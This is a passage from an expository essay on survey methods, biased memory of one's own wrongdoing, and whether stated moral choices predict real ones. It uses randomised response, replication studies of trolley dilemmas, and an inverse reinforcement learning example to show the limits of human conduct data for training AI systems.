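√(*λ*(1 − *λ*)/*n*) / (2*p* − 1)

For 1,000 people this comes to about 3.9 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 if everyone answered a direct question honestly. The researcher would need about 7,250 people to match the precision of 1,000 honest direct answers. She may still do better with randomised response if people lie when asked directly. If four in ten shoplifters denied it, a direct question would put the rate at 18% instead of 30%, and a larger sample would not reduce that error.

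*Controlling social desirability bias* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2020) describes the result as an estimate for the whole sample that keeps each individual's answer confidential. This is a serious limitation for anyone training an AI system. Only half of the people who say "yes" in the example have shoplifted, so a "yes" can't serve as a label for what that person did. About 16% of those who say "no" have also shoplifted. A developer could use the method to estimate how common some conduct is, or to compare large groups, but not to collect reliable examples of who did what.

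Like any promise of anonymity, the method also does nothing about honest misremembering.

### When innocent people count as guilty

Randomised response depends on people following odd instructions. A newer version, the crosswise model, does not use the cards. The respondent reads two questions together, one sensitive and one harmless, such as whether his mother was born in the first three months of the year. He says only whether his two answers are the same. The formula above still applies if *p* is the share of people who would say "yes" to the harmless question and *λ* is the share who say their two answers are the same.

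Researchers have usually judged these methods by asking one group directly and another indirectly. If more people in the second group seem to have done something shameful, they conclude that the indirect method made people more honest. *Handle with care*, which reports tests of the crosswise model on academics, calls this the "more-is-better" assumption and notes that it can fail when respondents cheat or ignore the rules. *Pouring water into wine* (2019) also points out that a higher rate of admitted wrongdoing need not come from more honesty.

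Careless answers can make a rare behaviour look much more common than it is. If a tenth of respondents ignore the instructions and answer yes or no at random, the estimate moves towards 50%. A true rate of 30% becomes 32%, which hardly matters, but a true rate of 5% becomes 9.5%. A researcher who assumes that higher estimates are more accurate will mistake this increase for hidden wrongdoing.

In *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann (2018) had people play dice games in which they could cheat, then compared what players admitted with what they had done. The crosswise model, a survey technique meant to encourage honest answers to sensitive questions, wrongly counted some people as cheaters. Earlier comparisons without a record of behaviour could not have detected these false positives, because they raise the number of apparent admissions just as greater honesty would.

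Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022) still defend the method, arguing in *More than random responding* that the crosswise model does more than collect random answers. *Detecting nonadherence without loss in efficiency* describes an extended version in which two groups get harmless questions with opposite odds. If people in both groups favour one answer regardless of the question, the two estimates will differ, which reveals the problem. But people who answer purely at random shift both estimates by the same amount, so the comparison can't detect them.

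### List experiments

A list experiment hides the sensitive answer in a count. The researcher gives half the respondents a list of four harmless activities and asks how many they have done, without asking which. The other half get the same list with shoplifting added. If the first group averages 2.1 activities and the second 2.4, about 30% of people have shoplifted.

This is easier to follow than drawing cards, but even less precise. With 500 people in each group, and counts that typically vary by one activity from person to person, the standard error is about 6.3 percentage points. Anyone who has done everything on the longer list also reveals it by answering "five". Like randomised response, the method produces a rate for the group but no label for any individual.

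### Asking people to be honest

A simpler remedy once looked very promising. In 2012, Lisa Shu and colleagues reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. The signature was supposed to remind them of their standards before they could lie. In one experiment, customers of a car insurer who signed at the top reported driving more miles than those who signed at the bottom. Since higher mileage can mean a higher premium, Shu and colleagues took the larger numbers as a sign of honesty.

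In 2020 the same researchers, with two others, published new experiments in which signing first made no difference. A year later, a post on the blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data. Among other oddities, the distances were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 miles, with none above that, unlike the distances real drivers cover. The journal retracted the 2012 paper.

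Other changes to a form have better support. Ansolabehere and Hersh cite an experiment in which offering respondents acceptable excuses for not voting reduced false claims of voting by eight percentage points. After the 2010 American elections, Hanmer, Banks and White told some respondents that the researchers could check public records to see whether they had voted. Dahlgaard and colleagues count this among the wording changes that remove some false claims. This suggests that at least some nonvoters knew they had not voted. But researchers can honestly give this warning only where records exist, and a researcher who has the records can use them instead of the answers.

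## Misremembering: how people recall their own wrongdoing

Warnings and promises of anonymity cannot correct an honest mistake of memory. To find out how often people misremember in their own favour, researchers need to study an act they can record exactly and give people a reason to recall it correctly.

### Splitting money and recalling it

Carlson and colleagues ran five experiments of this kind, two in a Zurich laboratory and three online. They recruited 3,190 people and analysed data from 2,235, after excluding those who misunderstood the task, suspected a trick or made extreme errors. Each participant split five sums of money with five anonymous strangers, choosing what percentage to give away each time. The sums were 10 to 30 Swiss francs in the laboratory and 10 to 30 cents online.

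After the splits, participants took a test of number skills for about five minutes. They then got a surprise question about what percentage they had given away on average. In the laboratory, they earned five francs if their answer was within 10% of the truth. Online, they lost 2% of a bonus for each percentage point of error.

In the first experiment, participants recalled giving more than they actually gave. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (*d* = 0.23), which psychologists usually consider small. The bias appeared in the less generous half of the group, but it did not differ significantly between the two halves.

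From the second experiment on, Carlson and colleagues asked each participant, before any money changed hands, what share would be acceptable. They could then separate people who gave less than the share they had named from people who gave at least that much. In the last experiment, the researchers decided how much participants gave.

| Experiment | People who gave less than their own standard | Their bias (*d*) | People who met their own standard | Their bias (*d*) |
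|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, laboratory | 69 | 0.54 | 165 | 0.02 |
| 3, online | 143 | 0.30 | 461 | 0.04 |
| 4a, online | 231 | 0.40 | 478 | 0.02 |
| 4b, online, amounts dictated | 217 | 0.28 | 362 | 0.02 |

People who met their own standard showed no significant bias in any of these experiments. That includes people who gave little because they thought little was fair. The bias seems to have arisen when people fell short of their own standard, whether that standard was high or low.

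The effects are modest. In experiment 3, 79 of the 143 people who fell short remembered correctly. Judging by the range that Carlson and colleagues report, about two thirds of the other 64 (roughly 43 people) recalled being more generous than they had been, and about 21 recalled being less generous. If ordinary forgetting causes errors in both directions equally often, it could account for around half of the flattering errors. One of the researchers told PsyPost, in *Selfish people misremember their actions and think they were more generous*, that most participants behaved in a way they considered moral and remembered it accurately.

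Some participants may have known the truth and given up part of the bonus to look generous. Carlson and colleagues think this is unlikely, because the participants were anonymous and knew that the researchers could see their real choices. In experiment 3, scores on a questionnaire about how much people want to look good explained little of the error in recall. People who fell short of their standard were also less confident in their memories, which suggests uncertainty more than lying.

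### Vanity or guesswork

Carlson and colleagues favour a motivated account, on which people misremember their selfishness because an accurate memory would threaten their view of themselves as moral. On the main rival account, the reconstructive one, people fill gaps in their memory with what they usually do or what they think is right. For example, a woman who normally shares fairly but can't remember exactly what she gave might reasonably guess that she gave a fair share. If she was stingy that day, she will remember herself as more generous than she was, even though she wasn't trying to protect her self-image.

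The two accounts predict different errors when people behave unusually well. If people fill gaps in memory with their own standard, those who gave more than it required should remember giving less than they did. The 276 participants in experiments 2 and 3 who gave more than their standard showed no such bias. Those who misremembered overstated and understated their giving about equally often.

This result counts against the idea that people fill gaps in memory with their standard, but less clearly against the idea that they fill them with their habits. The researchers had asked participants for a limit, such as the smallest share a person could acceptably give. Someone who regularly gives more than that would guess a generous amount and be about right.

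Experiments 4a and 4b tested the motivated account by removing people's responsibility for what they gave. In 4a, participants chose freely. In 4b, each participant had to move a slider to a given amount, supposedly set at random. The amounts were in fact those chosen by someone in 4a, which produced 579 pairs of people who had made the same five transfers. In these pairs, participants who had freely given less than their standard remembered giving more than they had (*d* = 0.42). Their partners, who had not chosen the amounts, showed no significant bias (*d* = 0.11), so the amounts alone do not explain the misremembering.

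Dictating the amounts did not remove the bias altogether. Participants whose dictated transfers fell below their own standard still tended to remember giving more than they had (*d* = 0.28). Carlson and colleagues attribute this to lingering feelings of responsibility, which about 30% of the participants in 4b reported. Among people whose transfers fell short, the bias was 0.50 for the 79 who felt some responsibility and 0.05 for the 138 who felt none.

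That pattern fits the motivated account, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers asked about responsibility after the memory test, so people who believed they had given generously may have been more willing to take responsibility. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups may have differed in other ways. The reconstructive account also predicts little bias here, because someone who thinks a random process set the amounts has no reason to guess them from her own habits or principles.

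*The Psychological Consequences of Advice Giving*, a recent study of people for whom giving generous advice meant some personal sacrifice, found both flattering and unflattering memory errors. Selfish advice was more likely to lead to flattering errors when generosity would have required little sacrifice. This supports the motivated account, since selfishness is hardest to excuse when generosity is easy. But advisers who had often made large sacrifices remembered being less generous than they had been. The study suggests that they regretted those sacrifices. Gap-filling would also explain this error if people assume that they usually look after themselves when a lot is at stake.

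Motivation therefore probably plays a part, but these experiments do not rule out a contribution from guesswork.

### "Unethical amnesia"

A better-known claim about memory and wrongdoing has held up less well. Kouchaki and Gino (2016), in *Memories of unethical actions become obfuscated over time*, reported nine studies with more than 2,100 participants. They concluded that people's memories of their own unethical acts become less clear and vivid, an effect they called unethical amnesia, and that this helps explain why people behave dishonestly again.

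In one study, participants played a coin-toss game in which they could cheat, and 43% did. Pacific Standard's *Memories of Unethical Behavior Fade Over Time* reports that the cheaters later remembered the game less well than the others did, but remembered the dinner they ate that evening no worse. This makes it less likely that cheaters just have poor memories, though they may have paid less attention to the game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Memories of Unethical Actions Fade Faster* reports that in another study, participants' memory scores for a die-throwing task predicted whether they would cheat.

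Stanley, Yang and De Brigard (2018), in *No evidence for unethical amnesia for imagined actions*, point out that the term "amnesia" conflates the vividness of a memory with its accuracy. Vividness is how clear and detailed a memory feels, and researchers measure it by asking people to rate their own memories. Accuracy is whether the memory is right. A memory can be vivid but false, or dim but accurate. Eight of the nine studies measured only vividness.

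The exception tested how accurately people remembered an act, but the act was imagined. Kouchaki and Gino had 88 people read a first-person story about a chemistry exam and imagine themselves in it. The student used a hidden cheat sheet in one version and resisted the temptation in the other. A week later, participants judged 18 statements about the story as true or false. Those who had imagined resisting got 15.23 right on average, compared with 14.37 for those who had imagined cheating. The difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049).

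Stanley and colleagues repeated this study twice with the same story and once with a new one, about a driver who hits a parked car and either leaves a note or drives away. Each repeat had more than two and a half times as many participants as the original study.

| Study | Participants | Correct answers after imagining the ethical act | Correct answers after imagining the unethical act |
|---|---|---|---|
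| Kouchaki and Gino, exam | 88 | 15.23 | 14.37 |
| Stanley and colleagues, exam | 228 | 12.52 | 13.15 |
| Stanley and colleagues, exam again | 232 | 13.24 | 13.15 |
| Stanley and colleagues, parked car | 228 | 12.68 | 13.11 |

None of the three new differences was statistically significant, and two were in the opposite direction to the original. In the second and third studies, looking only at people who found the story easy to imagine and thought the act was wrong did not change the result.

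These replications cast doubt on the claim that people remember imagined wrongdoing less accurately. As Stanley and colleagues say, they did not test vividness or real acts. The statements also covered only details that both versions of the story shared, such as the colour of the cheat sheet, so even the original result couldn't show that people forget whether they cheated.

A later replication probably did test vividness. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) let social scientists bet on which of 41 published online experiments would replicate. They then repeated the 12 that bettors rated most likely to replicate, the 12 rated least likely, and two others. Kouchaki and Gino's experiment was among the 12 rated least likely. FORRT's database of replications, in its entry *Memories of unethical actions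 become obfuscated over time*, records both this attempt and the one by Stanley and colleagues as failures.

Holzmeister and colleagues tested one result from each paper. The result they chose from Kouchaki and Gino came from a study with 258 participants. This must be one of the eight studies that measured how memories felt, because the accuracy study had 88 participants, but we can't tell from the sample size whether the acts were real or imagined. The replication, with 584 participants, failed to reproduce the result. This counts against that result, but not directly against the other seven studies.

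Some of the original data is also in question. Researchers accused Gino of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies, and some of her co-authors then began to record publicly who had handled the data in their joint work. In Many Co-Authors' *Memories Of Unethical Actions Become Obfuscated Over Time*, Kouchaki states that Gino took no part in collecting the data for six of the nine studies, including the accuracy study. Gino did help collect the data for the other three. Kouchaki never had the raw data for those three and does not have what she would need to reproduce their results. That is a reason to give them little weight until someone repeats them, though it is not evidence that anyone altered the data.

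Serious wrongdoing may be hard to forget. Stanley and colleagues cite interviews with 105 convicted criminals, half of whom had repeated, unwanted memories of their crimes. In another study they cite, 50 murderers remembered their killings more vividly than happy events. If memory does protect people's self-image, it may do so mainly for small offences, such as splitting money stingily or keeping a few coins of excess change.

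### Which acts come to mind

People can also maintain a flattering view of themselves by remembering their good behaviour more often than their bad behaviour. Saucet and Villeval (2019) had people divide money and later recall what they had done. Participants remembered their altruistic choices more often than their selfish ones, but this difference disappeared when a computer had made the choices at random. Paying for accuracy increased correct recall only of altruistic choices. Unlike Carlson and colleagues, Saucet and Villeval found no clear evidence that the errors themselves were biased in a flattering direction.

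Selective recall biases data even when every memory reported is true. Suppose a man has received too much change ten times, and returned it three times and kept it seven times. If he remembers all three returns but only four of the times he kept the money, he will seem to have returned it three times out of seven rather than three out of ten.

*Morality across time* describes research by Berntsen and colleagues in which about a quarter of the memories that people produced in response to cue words had moral content. When the researchers asked for memories of more personal importance, the share rose to over half. Memories of the person's own good deeds, such as returning a wallet found on a bus, dominated. This is consistent with selective memory but doesn't prove it, since people may do more right than wrong, and the researchers had no record to compare the memories with.

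Whether people forget their misdeeds may also depend on what they gain by forgetting. Galeotti and colleagues, in *Unethical amnesia responds more to instrumental than to hedonic motives* (2020), distinguish the pleasure of thinking well of oneself from the usefulness of a good record as an excuse. Someone who remembers her environmentally friendly acts, for example, can enjoy the memory or use it to justify a wasteful purchase. In large online experiments with a game that allowed cheating, wanting a good self-image was not enough to make people forget their lies, but they forgot more when forgetting gave them an excuse to avoid a later moral responsibility.

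This is hard to reconcile with the account of motivated misremembering that Carlson and colleagues defend, because their participants had no later decision to excuse. The findings may differ because a lie is a distinct event, while an average over five splits is easy to get slightly wrong.

### Remembered conduct as training data

The experiments by Carlson and colleagues suggest a simple model of what happens when a designer records conduct by asking people to remember it. Let *a* be the share a person gave, *s* the share that person considers fair, and *m* the share the person remembers giving. Then

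*m* = *a* + *k*(*s* − *a*) if *a* is less than *s*, and *m* = *a* otherwise

where *k* is a number between 0 and 1 for how far memory moves towards the standard. This is an average tendency, since many individuals make no error. Carlson and colleagues found support for its general shape: in experiments 2 and 3, they could predict what people remembered better from their giving and its distance from their standard than from their giving alone.

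The table uses an invented *k* of 0.2.

| Person | Share considered fair | Share given | Share remembered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 30% | 34% |
| Ben | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Clara | 30% | 50% | 50% |

Anna and Ben gave the same amount, but a system trained on their memories would learn that Anna is more generous. It would also estimate that she falls short of her own standard by 16 percentage points, when the true gap is 20. As with other shared errors, surveying more people wouldn't correct this. A designer who wants to know what people do should therefore trust their memories least where they act against their own beliefs.

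Asking people how sure they are might identify some of the inaccurate answers. In the three online experiments where Carlson and colleagues measured confidence, less confident people made larger errors, with correlations between −0.55 and −0.64. But discarding unsure answers would also disproportionately remove people who fell short, so the remaining sample would look more principled than the population.

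Most of the false reports in the shop example were probably deliberate rather than errors of this kind. Carlson and colleagues found mistakes in recalling an average amount, which were more likely when a person's five choices varied. A regular customer who sometimes returns excess change could easily overestimate how often she does so, but one who kept the money once, a week ago, would have to remember the opposite of what happened. Galeotti and colleagues' results suggest that people may forget a misdeed when forgetting gives them an excuse, but it would excuse little in an interview about last week's change.

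Memory drifts towards a person's own standard, whatever that is. Anna's remembered 34% is closer to what she thinks right than her actual 30%, so someone who wants AI systems to learn from moral judgements might welcome the drift. But someone who sees nothing wrong with giving nothing will tend to remember giving nothing. Clara's memory doesn't drift at all, so her data describe her conduct, while Anna's mix conduct and belief. A designer who has only the memories cannot tell which kind of data each person has supplied.

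The mixture also has no advantage over asking people directly what their standards are. Carlson and colleagues did this with one question before the money was split, and Anna would have answered 50%.

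## Whether stated moral choices predict real ones

Developers often need data about situations that nobody has recorded and few people can remember, so they ask people to imagine a case and say what they would do. The answers can make people in general look better or worse than they are. They can also fail to show which individuals will behave well, and one of these failures can occur without the other.

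Suppose an interviewer asks 100 customers whether they would return excess change, and a cashier then gives each of them too much. The table shows three invented outcomes.

| Outcome | Say they would return it | Do return it | Returners among those who said yes | Returners among those who said no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too optimistic but informative | 80 | 30 | 30 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Too optimistic and uninformative | 80 | 30 | 24 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
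| Right in total but uninformative | 30 | 30 | 9 of 30 | 21 of 70 |

In the top row, the survey greatly overstates the customers' honesty, but their answers still help predict who returns the money, since nobody who said "no" did so. In the bottom row, the survey's total is exactly right, but knowing a customer's answer doesn't help predict what he does, because 30% return the money whatever they answered.

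A developer who wants to know how common honesty is needs answers that are accurate in total, but building an assistant that acts as its user would act requires answers that distinguish one user from another.

### Pain against money

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared group averages in a choice between money and another person's pain. Each participant in the real version met another volunteer, who was secretly working with the experimenters, and felt a mild sample shock. The participant then went to a separate room with £20 and, in each of 20 rounds, could spend up to £1 to weaken a shock to the volunteer, with the full £1 cancelling it. After each decision, the participant watched a recorded video of the volunteer's hand reacting, believing it was live. At the end, a random draw multiplied the remaining money by up to ten, so a participant who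 spent nothing could leave with £200.

The 20 people who did the task for real kept an average of £12.52 of their £20. Another 26 people read a short description of the task and imagined doing it, and they said they would keep an average of £1.53. The difference is about two standard deviations (*d* = 2.05), which is very large for a psychology experiment. Everyone who did the real task kept some money, whereas only 7% of those who imagined it said they would keep any.

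FeldmanHall and colleagues also described the task to 88 other people and asked how real and imagined behaviour would compare. Of these, 74% expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real, but participants kept more.

The groups were small, and the experimenters treated them differently in ways that could have widened the gap. They told people in the real version that the study was about economic decisions, but told people in the written version that it was about shocks. People in the real version could also compromise by paying, say, 40p a round, while those in the written version were asked whether they would spend the £20 to stop all the shocks or keep it. The published average and spread for the written version are almost exactly what 26 people would produce if two kept everything and 24 kept nothing. Someone inclined to compromise had to choose one extreme, and probably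 chose to spend the money.

Disbelief that the shocks were real is a less likely explanation. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who doubted them, and the 15 who believed most firmly still kept £11.75.

A second study used three fuller versions of the imaginary task. One was a longer written description. In another, participants worked through all 20 rounds on a computer. In the fullest version, they also met the other volunteer and felt the sample shock, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. People kept more money with each step towards the real task, and those in the fullest version kept about as much as people playing for real.

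This suggests that people gave kind answers mainly because the short description left out so much, rather than because their answers had no consequences. But only 15 people took part in the most detailed version. If their choices varied as much as those in the real version, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of £3. The remedy is also hard to apply in surveys, which can use longer descriptions but can't introduce every respondent to the person who might get hurt.

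### Mice, meals and a virtual bridge

Trolley dilemmas offer no temptation of personal gain. In the original dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Bostyn and colleagues (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a version with mice. In a laboratory, students saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The experimenter said that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to shock the single mouse instead. No shock came when the time ran out. The experiment put 192 students in front of the cages, while 83 others read a description and said whether they would press the button.

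Colman, Gold and Pulford had already tested a different kind of harm. Their paper, *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, describes an experiment with meals for children in a Ugandan orphanage. Participants could click a switch to save five children from losing a meal, but this would make one other child lose a meal instead.

In *Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016), participants wearing a virtual-reality headset stood on a simulated footbridge behind a large man. They could use a joystick to push him onto the tracks and stop a trolley from killing five people. The table compares what people did in each experiment with what a separate group said they would do.

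| Choice | Said they would do it | Did it |
|---|---|---|
| Shock one mouse to spare five | 66% | 84% |
| Cost one child a meal to save five meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Cost one child a meal to save five meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |
| Push a virtual man to save five virtual people | 10% | 70% |

People facing a real choice were more willing to sacrifice one for five than people who only imagined it when the victims were mice, but less willing when the harm was children losing meals. Colman and colleagues suggest that calm people fail to foresee how strong feelings will affect them, which could explain the result with the mice, and warn against generalising from pain to other harms. Bostyn and Roets (2019), in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, point to other differences. The mice were in the room, whereas the children were on another continent and would lose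 their meals weeks later. The experimenters had also donated the meals, so the children gained overall whatever participants chose.

The virtual bridge produced the largest gap, but each group had only 20 people. Real consequences can't explain the gap, because nobody could be hurt. The people on the tracks shouted for help, and a voice told participants they could save these people by pushing the man. The vivid situation seems to have changed participants' choices, as in the most detailed imaginary version of the shock task.

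Colman and colleagues doubt that students in the mouse experiment believed the mice would be shocked. On average, the students later said they had been 55% sure that no shocks would come. Many of them therefore thought the shocks were possible but not certain. Bostyn and colleagues got the same results when they left out the 12 people who had been certain the mice were safe.

### From judgements to a person's own choice

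The mouse experiment also tested whether individual students' moral judgements predicted their conduct. One or two weeks before their laboratory session, the students read ten imaginary dilemmas and rated how morally appropriate it would be to sacrifice someone for the greater good. These ratings are moral judgements, not predictions of what the students themselves would do. If they predict conduct, students who approve more strongly of such sacrifices should be more likely to press the button.

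Bostyn and colleagues measured the link between students' approval scores and their choices with an odds ratio, the number by which the odds of pressing multiply when the score rises by one unit. It was 2.14 among students who imagined the cages (*p* = 0.030) and 1.35 among those who faced them (*p* = 0.406), so only the link with imagined choices was statistically significant. At these ratios, a one-unit rise in the score would take a student with a 66% chance of saying they would press to 81%, and a student with an 84% chance of really pressing to 88%. They concluded that research on hypothetical dilemmas "has little predictive value for actual behavior".

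Critics objected that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another don't show that the groups differ. They tested the difference directly and found it wasn't significant. Bostyn and Roets accept the point but reply that the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting even a medium-sized difference.

The published figures also imply a wide margin of error. Odds ratios from about 0.7 to 2.7 are compatible with the real-life result, so the link could have been absent or as strong as in the imagined case. The margin is wide partly because only about 31 of the 192 students didn't press the button, which left little variation for any score to predict.

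Two of the critics, Plunkett and Greene, calculated a different score by subtracting each student's approval of doing nothing from their approval of the sacrifice. This score had a borderline link with real choices. Bostyn and Roets reject the method, partly because it treats the two ratings as equally variable when they are not.

Students who approved more of sacrificing one for many reported less doubt and discomfort about their choice, and those of them who pressed the button did so sooner. The ratings therefore seem to have measured a real difference between the students, even if it had little effect on whether they pressed the button.

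Colman and colleagues add that nobody asked the students whether pressing this particular button was right. In another experiment with the Ugandan meals, they asked participants about the choice in front of them, and judgements of rightness were related to what participants did. But participants thought it less acceptable to save the five by dragging a photo of the single child into the path of the threat than by clicking a switch, even though they did not act significantly differently in the two cases.

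Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) question whether predicting conduct is the right test. As Bostyn and Roets summarise their argument, few of us will ever face such a dilemma, but we all judge people who do, and hypothetical cases show how we do it. This defence works for a developer whose target is moral judgement, but not for one who uses the same answers as a substitute for observing what people do.

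### Shocking people, twice

Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used people instead of mice and gave real shocks. The 794 participants in their two studies had answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas two weeks earlier. In the laboratory, each faced three people with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant walked up to the third and pressed a button on that person's shoulder.

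This time the hypothetical answers did predict real choices. The researchers call the link moderate in their abstract, while Bostyn calls it "only very modest" in the *Psyche* essay *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*. Even a very modest link is evidence that hypothetical answers reveal something about conduct. This study is also better evidence than the experiment with mice, because its sample was larger and the victims were human.

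After watching the shocks, participants had to make the same choice again with the same three people, and about a third switched. Bostyn writes that a person's first decision gave no indication of the second. Two thirds of people could still choose the same way twice if one option was popular. For example, if 80% of people pick it each time and the two choices are unrelated, 32% will switch (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

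Most participants who switched wanted to spread the pain fairly, so they were not simply being inconsistent. Someone who had spared the pair in the first round might think it unfair to shock the same person again. Others gave reasons that rarely come up in the standard dilemmas. One participant thought two people suffering together at least had each other. Another did not want to be responsible for choosing the victim.

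This is a problem for people who would rather learn from what others do than from what they say. Earlier choices helped predict later ones in the lottery experiment, but here the first choice did not predict the second, because the first round had changed what seemed fair. A developer would see a contradiction in the two choices alone, but could see a consistent concern for fairness by also asking for reasons.

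### Answers from years earlier

*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) used trolley dilemmas with real money at stake. In 15 scenarios, a trolley was about to destroy other participants' $1 bonuses, and each participant could divert it towards a different number of bonuses. The experimenter later drew some scenarios at random and paid people accordingly. All 301 participants had answered ordinary life-and-death trolley dilemmas online four to five years earlier.

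Some of those old answers predicted the new choices. People who had always chosen the option that killed fewer people were 13 percentage points more likely to destroy fewer bonuses in every scenario where the numbers differed (*p* = 0.003). People who had at least once let the trolley kill more people than necessary were 18 points more likely to let it destroy more bonuses than necessary (*p* = 0.035). Three similar comparisons gave differences of 5 to 13 points, none significant at the 5% level. Dickinson used one-tailed tests, which test for a difference only in the predicted direction and make significance easier to reach. He had committed to these tests before collecting the data.

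The 18-point difference is less certain than the 13-point one because only about 5% of participants, or about 14 people, let the trolley destroy more bonuses than necessary, which Dickinson calls an immoral omission. His definition includes refusing to destroy one bonus to save five, although he accepts that people can defend either choice in such a dilemma.

A cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people check answers that seem obvious, predicted choices more consistently than the old dilemmas did. Since participants gained nothing by destroying extra bonuses, some of the "immoral" choices may have been careless mistakes, and people who were careless years ago may still be careless now. Dickinson adjusted for scores on this test when he compared old and new choices, so carelessness of this kind probably doesn't explain the whole link between them.

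*Beyond Trolleyology* reports that people's sensitivity to consequences and to moral norms, as measured by a set of dilemmas, is fairly stable over one month, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84. Their general preference for inaction is much less stable, at 0.41. Answers to such dilemmas therefore seem to reflect some lasting features of a person, even though answers to hard cases in the kidney surveys changed from day to day.

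However, the people deciding in Dickinson's experiment kept their own bonus whatever they chose, and participants in the mouse and human-shock experiments had nothing to gain from either option. The results suggest that hypothetical answers give some indication of how a person will weigh one stranger's interests against another's. They don't show that a customer who says he would return excess change is more likely to do so. The survey of professors is closer to that case, because answering students' emails takes effort, and the professors' moral judgements hardly predicted whether they replied.

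### Daffodils and lost wallets

People tend to overestimate how generous they will be. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Epley and Dunning (2000) asked university students about a charity's upcoming daffodil sale. Of the students, 83% expected to buy at least one flower, but the students thought only 56% of their peers would. When the sale came, 43% bought one.

The students predicted other people's behaviour much more accurately than their own. In the shop example, an interviewer might therefore get a better estimate by asking people how many other customers would return the money than by asking what they would do themselves. This would remove some of the vanity from the answers, but it wouldn't help when people misunderstand the situation, as with the 88 people who expected participants to be kinder when the shocks were real.

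People can also be too pessimistic about others. For *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues had research assistants hand in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at places such as banks, hotels and museums in 40 countries. The transparent wallets contained the owner's contact details and either no money or the equivalent of about $13. Employees contacted the owner of 40% of the wallets without money and 51% of those with it. In the United States, Britain and Poland, the researchers also tried about $94, and the rate rose to 72%.

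Members of the public who forecast the results expected the opposite, that fewer people would report a wallet as the sum increased. They presumably saw the money as a temptation and overlooked how much more keeping a full wallet would feel like theft. The wallet results fit the restaurant experiments, where customers returned larger overpayments more often. However, the employees with the wallets were at work, where colleagues might have been watching, so they may have been more careful than a customer alone with his change.

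### Correcting what people say

If a developer can observe some real choices, she can use them to correct a larger survey. Let *s* be the share of people who say they would return the money. Let *h* be the share of those people who really return it, and *f* the share of everyone else who does. The real rate of return is then

*r* = *sh* + (1 − *s*)*f*

In the top row of the invented example, *h* is 0.375 and *f* is 0, so the real rate is 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30. If 60 out of 100 customers in a different group said yes, and *h* and *f* stayed the same, the developer could predict that 22 or 23 of the 100 would return the money. The calculation is useful for comparing groups even when most people overstate their honesty.

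The correction depends on *h* and *f* being similar in the new situation, and the experiments give little reason to expect that when the kind of harm changes. The share of people who shocked the single mouse was 18 percentage points higher than the share who said they would. Adding 18 points to the 91% of British participants who said they would reallocate a child's meal would give an impossible 109%, while the share who actually did so was 80%.

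Stated choices are therefore most useful when the developer has observed similar choices with similar stakes, or wants only a rough idea of how people differ in weighing others' interests. A difference of 13 percentage points, as in Dickinson's experiment, can help compare large groups, but it is too small for an assistant to rely on when it acts for one person. Stated choices are least trustworthy when people would have to give something up to act as generously as they say they would. A developer who can only ask people about such a case should at least describe it to them fully.

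## Whether a learner can tell values from failings

A system that copies people's conduct also copies their failings, but inverse reinforcement learning seems to offer a way to avoid this. If engineers can describe how people go wrong, a system might allow for those errors and work out what people value from their imperfect behaviour.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman give the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit. A program that assumes people do what they value could predict the next cigarette correctly and still conclude that this person values smoking. A program that allows for temptation could make the same prediction and conclude that the person would rather stop.

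### The standard choice model

Most methods of this kind assume that people tend to choose the better act but sometimes choose a worse one. In the standard model, known as Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an act *a* is

*P*(*a*) ∝ exp(*βR*(*a*))

where *R*(*a*) is the act's value to the person and *β* is how reliably the person picks the better act. Someone with a *β* of zero chooses at random, and someone with a very high *β* almost always picks the better act. When there are only two acts, the model gives

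*R*(return) − *R*(keep) = (1/*β*) × ln [*P*(return) / *P*(keep)]

In the shop example, 30% of customers return the excess change. With *β* = 1, the difference in value is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85, so customers seem to value keeping the money more than returning it.

Now suppose the engineer assumes that seeing the money adds 2 to the pull of keeping it, and that this temptation isn't part of what customers value on reflection. Removing it changes the difference from −0.85 to −0.85 + 2 = +1.15, so the same customers now seem to value returning the money.

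The answer also changes if we assume that half the customers never notice the mistake. Then 30 of the 50 who notice return the money, and the difference for that group is ln(0.6/0.4) = +0.41. An engineer who used the customers' self-reports instead of the till record would also get +0.41, because 60% say they returned the money.

| Data | Assumption about how customers choose | Value of returning minus value of keeping |
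|---|---|---|
| 30% returned it | They usually pick what they value more | −0.85 |
| 30% returned it | Temptation adds 2 to keeping | +1.15 |
| 30% returned it | Half never notice the mistake | +0.41 |
| 60% say they returned it | They usually pick what they value more | +0.41 |

A wrong assumption about people's errors can therefore reverse the inferred value, and so can a false report.

The value of *β* matters less in the simple model than in one that includes a temptation of fixed size. In the simple model, halving *β* to 0.5 changes −0.85 to −1.69, but keeping the money still comes out ahead. With *β* = 0.4 and a temptation of 2, the difference is −0.12 instead of +1.15.

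Like imitation learning, the calculation treats 100 customers as one person who sometimes returns excess change and sometimes keeps it. If 30 of them always return it and 70 never do, none of these numbers is true of any actual customer.

### Many explanations for the same behaviour

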